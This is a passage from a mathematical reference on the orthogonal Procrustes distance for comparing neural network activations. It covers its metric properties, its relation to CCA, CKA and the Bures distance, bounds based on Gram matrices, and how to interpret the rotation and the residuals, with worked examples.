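| Squared distance after optimal rescaling | 1 − cos² θ | 0.36 | 0 to 1 |

Singular values are never negative, so the cosine here cannot be negative and the angle never exceeds π/2. Klabunde and colleagues give a range of 0 to π for the angular metric because their definition also covers restricted sets of transformations, such as permutations, for which even the largest achievable cosine may be negative.

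Papers also use different names for these quantities. Ding and colleagues first describe the minimum as the squared distance, but then label it d_Proc and call it "the orthogonal Procrustes distance", with a range of 0 to 2. Maystre and colleagues use "Procrustes distance" for the unsquared form, as does *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023), which calls the angle the Riemannian shape distance. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) uses the squared distance and the cosine, which it calls "cosine shape similarity". *Geometric Stability* defines "Procrustes similarity" as one minus a ratio of squared norms, which reduces to the same cosine for matrices of norm 1.

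The last row of the table corresponds to a second SciPy function, scipy.spatial.procrustes, which centres both matrices, scales them to norm 1, and then rescales the second again to improve the fit. The best factor is cos θ, which leaves a squared difference of 1 − cos² θ. The function therefore returns 0.36 here, not the squared Procrustes distance of 0.40.

For matrices of norm 1, every form of the distance ranks pairs of networks in the same order, so the choice of form doesn't affect rank correlations, though it does affect individual values, averages and ratios. A published distance of 0.4 means an angle of 0.64 radians if it is the squared distance and 0.40 radians if it is the plain distance. Doubling the plain distance quadruples the squared one, and only the plain and angular forms obey the triangle inequality.

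*A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* tested whether implementations with the same name give the same values. Only two of the naming conventions it considered were consistent throughout: its own standardised names and a scheme that gives every implementation a separate name. Anyone who reports a Procrustes distance should therefore include the formula and say whether the matrices had norm 1.

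### Forbidding reflections

An orthogonal matrix has determinant 1 if it is a pure rotation and −1 if it includes a reflection. The solution VU^T can be either, but some applications allow only rotations. In chemistry, for example, a molecule and its mirror image can be different substances, so software that superimposes molecules must not reflect one onto the other.

If VU^T has determinant 1, it is already the answer. If it has determinant −1, the best pure rotation is

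Q = VDU^T, where D is diagonal with entries 1, …, 1, −1.

The −1 belongs in the last position, paired with the smallest singular value, σ_n. Lawrence and colleagues prove this from the fact that an orthogonal matrix with determinant −1 always reverses some direction exactly. If Q must be a pure rotation while VU^T has determinant −1, then Z = V^T QU has determinant −1 and must reverse a direction. The reversal changes that direction's contribution to the trace from some amount γ to −γ, so the trace falls by at least 2γ. Because γ is a weighted average of the singular values, it is at least σ_n, and the trace falls least when the reversed direction is the one that belongs to σ_n. The largest possible trace is then σ_1 + … + σ_{n−1} − σ_n, and the squared distance rises by 4σ_n.

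This procedure is called the Kabsch–Umeyama algorithm. Myronenko and Song (2009) report in *On the closed-form solution of the rotation matrix arising in computer vision* that researchers in different fields kept rediscovering it. Hanson and Norris published the solution for pure rotations in 1981, but few people noticed, and Umeyama derived it again in 1991, apparently unaware of their work.

The worked example needs no correction, because its Q is a pure rotation. Reversing the sign of the second network's shape neuron changes X^T Y to [[0, 4], [4, 0]], and the best Q becomes a reflection. The singular values are still 4 and 4, so the squared distance is still 4 when reflections are allowed. When they are forbidden, it rises to 4 + 4 × 4 = 20.

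Swapping two neurons is a reflection, which is a strong reason to allow reflections when comparing neural networks. In this reference's first example, the smaller singular value of X^T Y is 2, so forbidding reflections would raise the squared distance from 0 to 4 × 2 = 8. The distance would then be 2.83 between two networks that differ only in how their neurons are numbered. Williams and colleagues note that much of shape analysis permits only rotations, but their own Procrustes metric also permits reflections. In wide layers the choice usually matters little, since the smallest singular value tends to be close to zero.

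### When the best rotation is not unique

The distance always has a single value, but several rotations may achieve it. In the derivation, the trace is the sum of the terms σ_i z_ii. If σ_i is positive, z_ii must equal 1 to reach the maximum. If σ_i is zero, z_ii has no effect on the sum. When X^T Y has rank r, meaning r positive singular values, the best rotations are therefore all the matrices

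Q = V diag(I_r, W) U^T,

where I_r is the r by r identity matrix and W is any orthogonal matrix of size n − r. With reflections allowed, Q is unique exactly when X^T Y has full rank.

Network activations often don't meet this condition. Centred activations for m inputs have rank at most m − 1, so with 500 sentences and 768 neurons, the rotation is arbitrary in at least 269 directions. Neurons that never activate and columns of padding have the same effect. In the example in SciPy's documentation, one of the three columns contains only zeros, so the central entry of the rotation, printed as 1, could equally be −1.

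Myronenko and Song show that when the matrix has full rank, the best rotation is unique even if singular values repeat. In the worked example both singular values are 4, so U could be any orthogonal 2 by 2 matrix, and two programs may return different decompositions. The differences in U and V cancel, so every program will return the same quarter turn.

If reflections are forbidden, the best rotation is unique except in two cases, according to Myronenko and Song. In the first, X^T Y has rank below n − 1. A rank of exactly n − 1 is enough for uniqueness because requiring the rotation's determinant to be 1 fixes the one remaining sign. In the second, X^T Y has a negative determinant and its smallest singular value is repeated, so no single direction is the best one to reverse. The sign-reversed example above belongs to the second case, and every pure rotation gives the same squared distance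 of 20. It is also a counterexample to *Camera Pose Revisited* (2026), which treats a rank of n or n − 1 as sufficient for a unique rotation.

Near these exceptions, Q may be unique, but small errors in the data can change it substantially. Suppose X^T Y is diagonal with entries 18 and 0.01. The best Q is the identity. If noise changes the second entry to −0.01, the best Q reverses the second axis, although the nuclear norm is 18.01 in both cases. Researchers who need only the distance can ignore this, but those who plan to apply Q to new inputs should first inspect the singular values of X^T Y, because the new inputs may activate directions in which the original data did not reliably determine Q.

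## What the distance is guaranteed to satisfy

The Procrustes distance is a metric, so it satisfies the triangle inequality. If two networks each lie within 0.1 of a third, they lie within 0.2 of each other. The distance between two networks and the difference between their Gram matrices (tables of dot products) also bound each other, so networks that are close together must have similar Gram matrices.

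### Why the distance is a metric

The orthogonal Procrustes distance d is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, d(X, Y) ≤ d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y), and is zero only when X and Y are equivalent, meaning that X = YQ for some orthogonal Q. Because two different matrices can be at distance zero, d is, strictly speaking, a metric on classes of equivalent matrices, not on the matrices themselves.

Williams and colleagues prove that minimizing any metric between X and Y over a set of transformations of Y gives another metric if the set meets two conditions. First, the set must be a group, which means that it contains the identity, the inverse of each member and the product of any two members. Second, each member must be an isometry, which means that applying it to both matrices leaves the original distance between them unchanged. Orthogonal matrices meet both conditions. The inverse of Q is Q^T, which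 is also orthogonal, the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, and ||XQ − YQ|| = ||(X − Y)Q|| = ||X − Y||.

The condition on zero distances holds because the distance measures the difference between X and YQ for the best orthogonal Q. This difference is zero exactly when some Q gives X = YQ.

To show that the distance is symmetric, let Q be the best rotation of Y onto X, so that d(X, Y) = ||X − YQ||. Multiplying X − YQ on the right by Q^T preserves its norm, so ||XQ^T − Y|| = d(X, Y). The best rotation of X onto Y does at least as well as Q^T, so d(Y, X) ≤ d(X, Y). Exchanging X and Y gives the opposite inequality, so the two distances are equal. This argument uses inverses and the isometry condition.

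For the triangle inequality, let P be the best rotation of Z onto X and R the best rotation of Y onto Z. Then

d(X, Y) ≤ ||X − YRP|| ≤ ||X − ZP|| + ||ZP − YRP|| = ||X − ZP|| + ||Z − YR|| = d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y).

The first inequality holds because RP is in the group, so the best rotation does at least as well as RP. The second is the ordinary triangle inequality. The isometry condition then removes P from the last term.

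The result can fail if either condition is dropped. Rotations of up to 10 degrees, for example, do not form a group, because two of them can add up to 20 degrees. If only these rotations were allowed, a network would be at distance 0 from its copy rotated by 10 degrees, and that copy would be at distance 0 from one rotated by 20 degrees, but the first and last could be at a positive distance, which would violate the triangle inequality. Rescaling is not an isometry, and allowing only rescaling can make the distance asymmetric. If ||X|| = 1, ||Y|| = 10 and the angle between them is 30 degrees, the smallest difference is 0.5 when Y is rescaled to fit X, and 5 when X is rescaled to fit Y.

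The result also holds for smaller groups of orthogonal matrices, such as permutations, pure rotations, and, for convolutional layers, combinations of channel rotations and grid shifts.

The angular Procrustes distance is a metric by the same proof, with the angle between two matrices replacing ||X − Y||. The angle must then obey the triangle inequality itself. Let X, Y and Z have norm 1, and let X be at angle a from Z and Y at angle b from Z. Treating each matrix as one long vector,

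X = Z cos a + U sin a and Y = Z cos b + V sin b,

where U and V have norm 1 and are perpendicular to Z. The dot product of X and Y is cos a cos b + ⟨U, V⟩ sin a sin b. Since ⟨U, V⟩ is at least −1, the dot product is at least cos a cos b − sin a sin b = cos(a + b), and the angle between X and Y is at most a + b. The version of this proof in Williams and colleagues' supplement omits the step of scaling U and V to norm 1, which the formulas require.

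These proofs still hold if each network's activations are prepared separately, as with centring, scaling to norm 1 and zero-padding to a common width. Using PCA to reduce the wider network in each pair can break the triangle inequality. In the first four-photograph example, this reduction puts both X and a copy of X with the shape neuron's activations doubled at distance 0 from the network with only a brightness neuron. But X and the copy are 1.41 apart, because they have the same width and are compared without reduction. Reducing every network to the same number of components avoids this problem.

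### Scores that break the triangle inequality

The squared Procrustes distance is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. Let ||X|| = 1, and compare X, 2X and 3X without removing scale. The distance is 1 from X to 2X, 1 from 2X to 3X, and 2 from X to 3X, which satisfies the triangle inequality. The squared distances are 1, 1 and 4, and 1 + 1 is less than 4. Squared distances satisfy only a weaker inequality, d²(X, Y) ≤ 2d²(X, Z) + 2d²(Z, Y).

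Scaling every matrix to norm 1 makes X, 2X and 3X identical, but it doesn't make the squared distance a metric. The table compares three networks whose matrices have norm 1. One responds only to brightness, one only to shape, and one equally to both.

| Pair | Cosine | 1 − cosine | Squared distance | Distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness only and both | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 45° |
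| Both and shape only | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 45° |
| Brightness only and shape only | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 90° |

Under the triangle inequality, each value in the last row can be at most the sum of the two above it. The distance and the angle satisfy this, but the squared distance and 1 − cosine do not.

Linear CKA equals the Procrustes cosine for these three pairs, so 1 − CKA also violates the triangle inequality. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* shows that 1 − CKA is half the squared Euclidean distance between the two centred Gram matrices after each is scaled to norm 1. The angle between these matrices is arccos(CKA), which is a metric because angles obey the triangle inequality. Taking the arccosine also works for RSA with Spearman's rank correlation, because that correlation is the cosine between two centred lists of ranks.

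The difference between 1 − cosine and the angle matters most for similar networks. For a small angle θ in radians, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so it behaves like a squared distance. When the cosine is close to zero, 1 − cos θ is almost linear in θ. Williams and colleagues therefore expected 1 − mean CCA to violate the triangle inequality more often in large collections of similar networks, and they found violations in both collections they tested.

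Linear regression has a different problem, which is that its score depends on which network is used to predict the other. An arccosine cannot fix this. The usual score, R², is the share of the target's variance that the best linear prediction explains. In the first example, X predicts the brightness-only network perfectly because the regression can ignore the shape neuron, so R² = 1. In the opposite direction, R² = 0.9, because the brightness neuron accounts for 18 of the 20 units in ||X||² and no linear map can recover the shape neuron's activity from it.

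### CCA as a Procrustes distance

CCA ignores all invertible linear changes of coordinates, most of which are not isometries, so the metric proof does not apply to it directly. It does apply after whitening, which makes all directions in the activations equally strong and all neurons uncorrelated. For a centred matrix X with full column rank, the whitened matrix is

X_w = X(X^T X)^{−1/2}, which satisfies X_w^T X_w = I.

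In matrix form, CCA looks for weights A and B that maximise tr(A^T X^T YB), subject to A^T X^T XA = I and B^T Y^T YB = I. Let H = (X^T X)^{1/2}A and J = (Y^T Y)^{1/2}B. The constraints then require H and J to be orthogonal, and the quantity to maximise becomes

tr(H^T X_w^T Y_w J) = tr(X_w^T Y_w Q), where Q = JH^T.

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem for the whitened activations. The maximum is the nuclear norm of X_w^T Y_w, whose singular values are the canonical correlations ρ_1, …, ρ_n. Each whitened matrix has norm √n, so the Procrustes cosine is (ρ_1 + … + ρ_n)/n, which is mean CCA. So arccos(mean CCA) is the angular Procrustes distance between the whitened activations, and it is a metric. Some papers average the squared correlations instead. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) notes that this average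 is related to linear CKA on whitened activations. The two are equal, so the arccosine of this average is also a metric.

Whitening amplifies noise in weak directions, and it is impossible if some direction has no activity at all. Williams and colleagues therefore define a family of metrics with a parameter α, which runs from 0 (CCA) to 1 (Procrustes). Intermediate values whiten the activations partially, but the main text and the supplement of their paper define this differently. For centred X, the partially whitened matrices are:

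- main text: X(αI + (1 − α)(X^T X)^{−1/2})
- supplement: X((1 − α)X^T X + αI)^{−1/2}

A direction with singular value σ has strength ασ + 1 − α under the first formula and σ/√((1 − α)σ² + α) under the second. Both expressions equal 1 when α = 0 and σ when α = 1, but they generally differ when α is between 0 and 1. The table gives the angular distance between X and Z from the first example, where Z is X with its shape neuron tripled.

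| α | Main text | Supplement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (CCA) | 0° | 0° |
| 0.5 | 20.3° | 5.0° |
| 0.5, all activations ten times larger | 25.8° | 0.1° |
| 1 (Procrustes) | 26.6° | 26.6° |

Both formulas give a metric for every α, but the meaning of an intermediate α depends on the size of the activations. Larger activations move the main text's version towards Procrustes and the supplement's version towards CCA. Adding inputs has the same effect, because it increases the entries of X^T X. Harvey and colleagues use the supplement's version but divide X^T X by the number of inputs, which removes the dependence on the number of inputs but not on the size of the activations. A paper that reports results for α = 0.5 should therefore state the formula and the scaling of the activations.

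### Computing the distance from Gram matrices

CKA and RSA compare tables of relationships between inputs, while the Procrustes distance seems to require a rotation of the neurons. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances* proves that the Procrustes distance can also be computed from the Gram matrices alone. Let K_X = XX^T and K_Y = YY^T for centred X and Y. Gram matrices have no negative eigenvalues, so each has a unique square root K^{1/2} that also has none. The Bures distance, which physicists use to compare quantum states, is defined by

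B² = tr K_X + tr K_Y − 2 tr((K_X^{1/2} K_Y K_X^{1/2})^{1/2}),

and it equals the Procrustes distance between X and Y.

The Bures formula matches d² = ||X||² + ||Y||² − 2||X^T Y||_* term by term. The first two terms match because tr K_X = ||X||² and tr K_Y = ||Y||². For the third, the singular values of X^T Y are the square roots of the eigenvalues of X^T K_Y X. Moving a factor from one end of a product to the other does not change the nonzero eigenvalues, so X^T K_Y X, K_Y XX^T = K_Y K_X and K_X^{1/2} K_Y K_X^{1/2} all have the same ones. The sum of their square roots is therefore both the nuclear norm and the trace in the Bures formula.

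In the worked example from the previous section, one network responds twice as strongly to brightness as to shape, and the other does the reverse. K_X has eigenvalues 8 for the brightness pattern and 2 for the shape pattern, and K_Y has 2 and 8 for the same two patterns. The trace in the last term is √(8 × 2) + √(2 × 8) = 8, so d² = 10 + 10 − 16 = 4. This is the same answer as before, but the calculation doesn't require finding the quarter turn that aligns the networks.

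A researcher can compute the distance without finding the rotation, but can still find it for uses such as carrying vectors from one model to another. Two laboratories could compare their networks by exchanging only Gram matrices. The Gram form also takes less computation when there are fewer inputs than neurons. For 500 sentences and 4,096 neurons, X^T Y has almost 17 million entries, while each Gram matrix has 250,000. The size of a Gram matrix depends only on the number of inputs, so the distance remains a metric when the networks have different widths.

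Uhlmann's theorem, from quantum information theory, explains the equality geometrically. Activation matrices of the same width that share a Gram matrix are all rotations of one another. The trace in the Bures formula is the largest dot product between any matrix with Gram matrix K_X and any matrix of the same width with Gram matrix K_Y. Finding that maximum is the orthogonal Procrustes problem.

Linear CKA uses the same Gram matrices but measures the difference between them in another way, and neither score can be reliably converted into the other. If K_X and K_Y have ranks r_X and r_Y, then

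CKA / √(r_X r_Y) ≤ cos² θ ≤ min(r_X, r_Y) × CKA,

where θ is the angular Procrustes distance. If both ranks are 100 and CKA is 0.5, these bounds allow cos² θ to be anywhere from 0.005 to 1. The same paper reports that the Procrustes cosine can differ from CKA by a factor of two or three.

### Distances and dot products

Let ε = ||XX^T − YY^T||, the size of the difference between the Gram matrices. A small Procrustes distance forces ε to be small too. To prove this, first rotate Y to align it with X, which does not change YY^T and makes ||X − Y|| = d. Then

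XX^T − YY^T = X(X − Y)^T + (X − Y)Y^T, so ε ≤ (||X|| + ||Y||) d.

For matrices of norm 1, the Gram difference is at most twice the distance.

The converse is weaker because dot products depend on the squares of strengths. Suppose X and Y differ only in one direction, which has strength s in X and √(s² + ε) in Y. The Gram difference is ε, and the distance is √(s² + ε) − s. If ε = 0.0001, the distance is about 0.00005 when s = 1, but 0.01 when s = 0. A bound that covers very weak directions must therefore grow with √ε rather than ε. Arias-Castro, Javanmard and Pelletier (2019) analyse an example of this kind in *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration*.

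Maystre and colleagues prove such a bound:

d ≤ (2D)^{1/4} √ε,

where D is the embedding dimension, which is the number of columns in X and Y. The proof works with the square roots of the Gram matrices and has three steps.

1. K_X^{1/2} has the same Gram matrix as X, and K_Y^{1/2} the same as Y, so the Procrustes distance between the two square roots is also d. Without any rotation, the difference between them can only be larger or equal, so d ≤ ||K_X^{1/2} − K_Y^{1/2}||. Maystre and colleagues reach this step by constructing a rotation, but it also follows from the Bures equality.
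2. Let σ_i be the singular values of K_X^{1/2} − K_Y^{1/2}. An inequality due to Powers and Størmer, which Kittaneh extended, gives √(Σσ_i⁴) ≤ ε.
3. Each square root has rank at most D, so at most 2D of the σ_i are nonzero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σσ_i² ≤ √(2D) √(Σσ_i⁴).

Together, these steps give d² ≤ √(2D) ε.

The bound is tight, meaning that some pairs of networks reach it exactly. For example, two one-neuron networks of norm 1 reach it if one responds only to brightness and the other only to shape. Here D = 1, and ε, d and the bound all equal √2. Maystre and colleagues give examples for every D, in which each network is equally active in D directions and the two have no pattern of responses in common. With norm 1 and D = 768, such networks are at the maximum distance, √2, but their Gram difference is only 0.05. It is this small because each Gram matrix has a norm of only 0.036,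 so a Gram difference should be judged relative to the norms of the Gram matrices.

Let δ be the root-mean-square difference between the two networks' dot products over all pairs of inputs, so that ε = mδ. The theorem then implies that the average squared distance between matching rows after alignment is at most √(2D) δ, however many inputs there are. If all rows have length one, D = 768 and δ = 0.01, this limit is 0.39, compared with a squared distance of 2 between perpendicular rows. For rows of length one, √(2D) δ also limits the mean squared error in dot products when a search system compares an aligned vector from one model with the other model's vectors.

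The factor 2D covers the worst case, in which the Gram difference is spread evenly over as many directions as possible. Harvey and colleagues had already proved a finer result using the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y,

R = (Σ|λ_i|)² / Σλ_i²,

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of K_X − K_Y. R measures how many directions the difference effectively occupies, and it is at most 2D. With S = ||X||² + ||Y||², their bounds are

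S − √(S² − Rε²) ≤ d² ≤ √R ε.

Replacing R with 2D in the upper bound gives Maystre and colleagues' theorem. The proof of the earlier result does not use centring, although Maystre and colleagues say that the result applies only to centred activations. Harvey and colleagues use these bounds to relate the Procrustes distance to linear readouts.

The bound from Arias-Castro and colleagues depends instead on the weakest direction in X. If X has full column rank, σ_min is its smallest singular value, and ε is at most σ_min²/2, then

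d ≤ (1 + √2) ε/σ_min.

This bound shrinks in proportion to ε, so it is better for very small differences, but it is useless when X has a direction with almost no activity. Arias-Castro and colleagues conjectured a smooth transition between the two kinds of bound as X approaches a matrix without full rank. Maystre and colleagues say their theorem settles that conjecture.

Maystre and colleagues also argue that their bound is tighter when there are many inputs, because the older bound on the average squared distance grows with m. The older bound grows this way only if σ_min stays fixed. Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that for centred data σ_min = √m ω, where ω is the smallest standard deviation of the cloud of points in any direction. Substituting this into the older bound gives an average squared distance of at most 5.83 δ²/ω², which also does not depend on m. For D of 5 or more, this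 bound is the tighter one whenever its condition, δ ≤ ω²/2, holds. But the condition is very strict for wide models. With rows of length one and D = 768, ω² is at most 1/768, so δ would have to be below about 0.0007. The main advantage of Maystre and colleagues' theorem is that it still applies when the points vary little in some directions.

The table gives the values of all the bounds for two cases based on the worked example. In the first, X and Y are the two networks in that example. In the second, Y is a copy of X whose shape neuron is 1% stronger.

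| Quantity | Brightness and shape strengths exchanged | Shape neuron 1% stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Gram difference ε | 8.49 | 0.040 |
| Lower bound from the two-line proof | 1.34 | 0.006 |
| Lower bound, Harvey and colleagues | 2.00 | 0.006 |
| **Procrustes distance** | **2.00** | **0.014** |
| Upper bound, Harvey and colleagues | 3.46 | 0.20 |
| Upper bound, Maystre and colleagues | 4.12 | 0.28 |
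| Upper bound, Arias-Castro and colleagues | 9.46 | 0.069 |

In the first case, ε is too large for the simple form of Arias-Castro and colleagues' bound, so the table uses their general form, ε/σ_min + D^{1/4}√ε. The resulting bound is looser than √20, about 4.47, which is the limit set by the norms alone. In the second case, their bound is about four times tighter than Maystre and colleagues', but still almost five times the true distance. These upper bounds can guarantee a good alignment when dot products agree closely, but they are poor estimates of the distance, which is easy to compute exactly.

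## Reading the distance, the rotation and the residuals

The Procrustes calculation produces a distance, a rotation and a matrix of residuals, which are the differences that remain after the rotation. The distance limits how far the outputs of matching linear readouts can differ. The rotation shows how the neurons of one network can be combined to approximate those of the other, and the residuals show where the two networks differ for each input and direction. Each of these uses has limits, and other measures share some of the advantages.

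### Which inputs differ

The squared distance is a sum over inputs. If x_i and y_i are the rows of X and Y for input i, then

d² = r_1² + … + r_m², where r_i = ||x_i − y_i Q||.

The number r_i is the residual of input i, and sorting the inputs by residual shows which ones the aligned networks differ on most. In the worked example, where one network responds twice as strongly to brightness as to shape and the other does the reverse, d² is 4 and each of the four photographs contributes 1, so no single photograph explains the disagreement.

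Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, used residuals to sort 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They rotated the activations of four large image networks onto a shared average and measured how far each network's response to each image lay from that average. They also compared each item's near neighbours in the image networks with its near neighbours in language models given the captions. These neighbours matched up to twice as well for images with small residuals as for images with large ones. An image's residuals in three of the image networks also weakly predicted its residual in the fourth, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.43.

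These residuals are plain lengths, so an image can have a large residual partly because it produces strong activations. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, avoided this by using the cosine between aligned rows as the score. They also computed the rotations on one set of inputs and the scores on another. Across 21 image networks, agreement was highest on clear, typical images and lowest on cluttered or ambiguous ones. Across language models, agreement was higher for sentences with more predictable wording, although the partial correlation was only 0.19. Scores from untrained image networks were largely unrelated to those from trained ones, which suggests that the pattern comes from learning.

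A large residual does not show that an input is the source of the disagreement, because the rotation is a compromise among all the inputs. Suppose a third network is a copy of X from the worked example, except that its activations for the bright and dark photographs are turned by 30 degrees. The best rotation turns everything back by about 24 degrees, which leaves these residuals:

| Photographs | Change in the copy | Angle left after alignment | Residual | Contribution to d² |
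|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, dark | Turned by 30° | 5.9° | 0.20 each | 0.04 each |
| Round, angular | None | 24.1° | 0.42 each | 0.17 each |

The two photographs whose activations did not change have the larger residuals. The bright and dark photographs produce activations twice as long, so the same angular error on them adds four times as much to the total squared error, and the rotation therefore fits them more closely. Only the angle between the two pairs differs between the networks, and we cannot tell from the residuals which pair moved. Computing the rotation on separate inputs, as Saha and colleagues did, stops a test input from influencing its own score, but the score still depends on the inputs used to compute the rotation.

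Other measures can also score individual inputs. The squared difference between two Gram matrices is a sum over rows, so it also splits by input. In the worked example, each photograph contributes 18 of the total of 72. Saha and colleagues mention an earlier measure, pointwise normalised kernel alignment, that scores each input by its relations to the other inputs. They object that its scores change with the set of inputs and apply to only two networks at a time. Procrustes with a fixed rotation, by contrast, can score a new input without reprocessing the old ones.

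### Which directions differ

A singular value decomposition can also split the residual matrix X − YQ by direction. This shows whether the networks differ along a few directions, which a small correction might repair, or along many.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, did this for small language models, each trained on text in a single language. They gave an English model and a second model translations of the same sentences, rotated the English activations onto those of the second model, and examined what remained. The results below are from layer 8, which has 768 neurons. Effective rank estimates how many directions a matrix occupies, from 1 to 768.

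| English paired with | Effective rank, second model | Effective rank, residual | Residual outside the second model's top 10 directions | Outside its top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 67 | 246 | 93% | 73% |
| Russian | 45 | 202 | 93% | 73% |
| Chinese | 43 | 180 | 91% | 69% |
| Arabic | 53 | 147 | 88% | 68% |

The residuals were large, with norms 0.79 to 0.93 times those of the second model's activations. For matrices of equal norm, this would mean a Procrustes cosine of 0.57 to 0.69. Yet at this layer, the French vector closest to a rotated English sentence vector was that of the correct translation 98% of the time. The distance can therefore be large even when nearly all inputs are matched correctly, if the disagreement is spread thinly over many directions.

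Zhou and colleagues conclude that the residual matters little to the models because it lies mostly in directions where the second model's activations barely vary. The percentages only partly support this. A residual spread evenly over all 768 directions would have 99% of its squared norm outside the top 10 directions and 93% outside the top 50, so the actual residuals are more concentrated in the stronger directions than an even spread would be. A direction with little variance may also carry information that later layers use. In the deletion test on BERT described earlier, removing the weakest 55% of components lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy by five percentage points.

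### Inspecting the rotation

Column j of YQ is a weighted sum of the second network's neurons, with the weights in column j of Q. The squares of these weights add up to 1, so each square gives the share of one neuron in the mixture. In the worked example,

Q = [[0, −1], [1, 0]].

The first column shows that neuron 2 of the second network corresponds to neuron 1 of the first. The second column shows that neuron 1 of the second network corresponds to neuron 2 of the first, with its sign reversed. Because each neuron has a single counterpart, the rotation recovers this correspondence exactly. When the two networks mix features differently, most columns of Q contain many small weights and are hard to interpret.

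Maystre and colleagues found a pattern in the rotations between text embedding models trained with the Matryoshka method, which puts as much information as possible into the first dimensions of a vector so that users can shorten it with little loss of accuracy. The rotation between two such models typically mapped the first 16 to 32 dimensions of one onto the leading dimensions of the other. In a random 768-dimensional rotation, the first 32 dimensions would on average account for only about 4% of the squared weights in any column.

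Matryoshka training can produce this pattern because it also trains shortened vectors, such as the first 32 dimensions, to work on their own. Rotating the whole vector changes what those dimensions contain, so the training objective does not treat all rotations as equivalent. For models with no such reason to prefer particular axes, a rotation without visible structure is not evidence of how similar the models are, because two clouds of points with the same shape can differ by any rotation.

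The data may leave part of Q undetermined, and any pattern in that part is meaningless. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) notes this limit when using a Procrustes rotation to move the final classifying layer of one network into another. Checking that Q^T Q = I does not reveal the problem, because every possible solution for Q is orthogonal.

It is safer to inspect the part of the rotation that the data determine. If X^T Y = USV^T, and U_r and V_r hold the first r columns of U and V, then V_r U_r^T is the part of the rotation that belongs to the r largest singular values. It is unique if σ_r > σ_{r+1}. The individual columns of U and V are less safe to interpret because they are arbitrary when singular values repeat, as in the worked example.

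### How much each direction counts

Procrustes, CKA and CCA give different weight to strong and weak directions. Ding and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified case in which the two matrices have the same singular vectors but different singular values. The networks then contain the same patterns of response across inputs, such as "bright against dark", but at different strengths. Let a_i and b_i be the strengths of pattern i in X and Y. The singular values of X^T Y are then the products a_i b_i, and the formula for the squared Procrustes distance becomes

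d² = Σa_i² + Σb_i² − 2Σa_i b_i = Σ(a_i − b_i)².

Each pattern contributes the squared difference between its two strengths. For linear CKA, the same substitution gives

CKA = Σa_i² b_i² / √(Σa_i⁴ Σb_i⁴).

CKA multiplies the square of each pattern's strength in one network by the square of its strength in the other, so the strongest patterns dominate the score. CCA gives a correlation of 1 for every pattern present in both networks, however much its strength differs between them.

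In the worked example, the strengths are √8 and √2 in the first network and √2 and √8 in the second. The squared distance is (√8 − √2)² + (√2 − √8)² = 4, as before. The Procrustes cosine is 8/10 = 0.8, and CKA is (16 + 16)/68, or about 0.47. Both canonical correlations are 1, so the networks contain the same patterns and their Procrustes distance comes entirely from differences in strength.

Networks may also have different patterns. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, studied this by replacing one principal component of a dataset with random noise of the same variance. If λ_k is the component's variance, the similarity between the original and altered data is approximately

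Procrustes cosine = 1 − λ_k/Σλ_i, and CKA = 1 − λ_k²/Σλ_i².

Losing a component lowers the Procrustes cosine in proportion to the component's variance, and lowers CKA in proportion to the square of that variance. Both formulas matched calculations on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains. The angular distance is even more sensitive to weak components, because the arccosine is steep near 1. Losing a component with 1% of the variance lowers the cosine to 0.99, which corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees.

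The table compares the measures in four constructed cases. The second case compares the first network from the opening example, in which brightness accounts for 90% of the variance, with a copy whose shape neuron is a tenth as strong. In the last two, the networks share some patterns, and the remaining patterns in each are uncorrelated with anything in the other network.

| Case | Procrustes cosine | Linear CKA | Mean CCA |
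|---|---|---|---|
| A. Worked example: strengths exchanged | 0.80 | 0.47 | 1 |
| B. Shape neuron reduced to a tenth | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1 |
| C. One strong pattern shared (50% of the variance), 50 weak ones not shared (1% each) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| D. 900 weak patterns shared (0.1% each), one strong one not shared (10%) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

In Case C, the networks share only one of 51 patterns, but CKA is almost at its maximum, which is the usual complaint about CKA. Case D shows the opposite failure. The networks share 90% of their variance, but CKA is close to zero because CKA squares each pattern's variance, so one pattern with 10% of the variance outweighs the other 900 combined.

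Cloos and colleagues also searched for the combinations of scores that are possible for a fixed dataset. On one set of brain recordings, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but the converse did not hold. Case D shows that this guarantee does not hold for all data. It depends on how the variance is distributed, and it fails when there is a single moderately strong direction above a long tail of weak ones.

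Weak directions deserve more weight if they hold information that the network uses, because CKA can miss the loss of that information. If they hold mostly noise, the Procrustes distance will count differences in noise as differences between networks.

### What the distance implies for linear readouts

A linear readout predicts a quantity, such as the brightness of a photograph, from a weighted sum of neurons. With weights w, its outputs for all m inputs are the entries of Xw. If Q is the best rotation of Y onto X, the readout on Y with weights Qw is a natural counterpart. Its outputs are YQw, and

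||Xw − YQw|| = ||(X − YQ)w|| ≤ ||X − YQ|| ||w|| = d ||w||.

The inequality holds because multiplying a vector by a matrix scales its length by at most the matrix's Frobenius norm. The two readouts also have weights of equal length, since ||Qw|| = ||w||, so the counterpart does not need larger weights to achieve its accuracy. Both results hold for any target and any method of training the readout.

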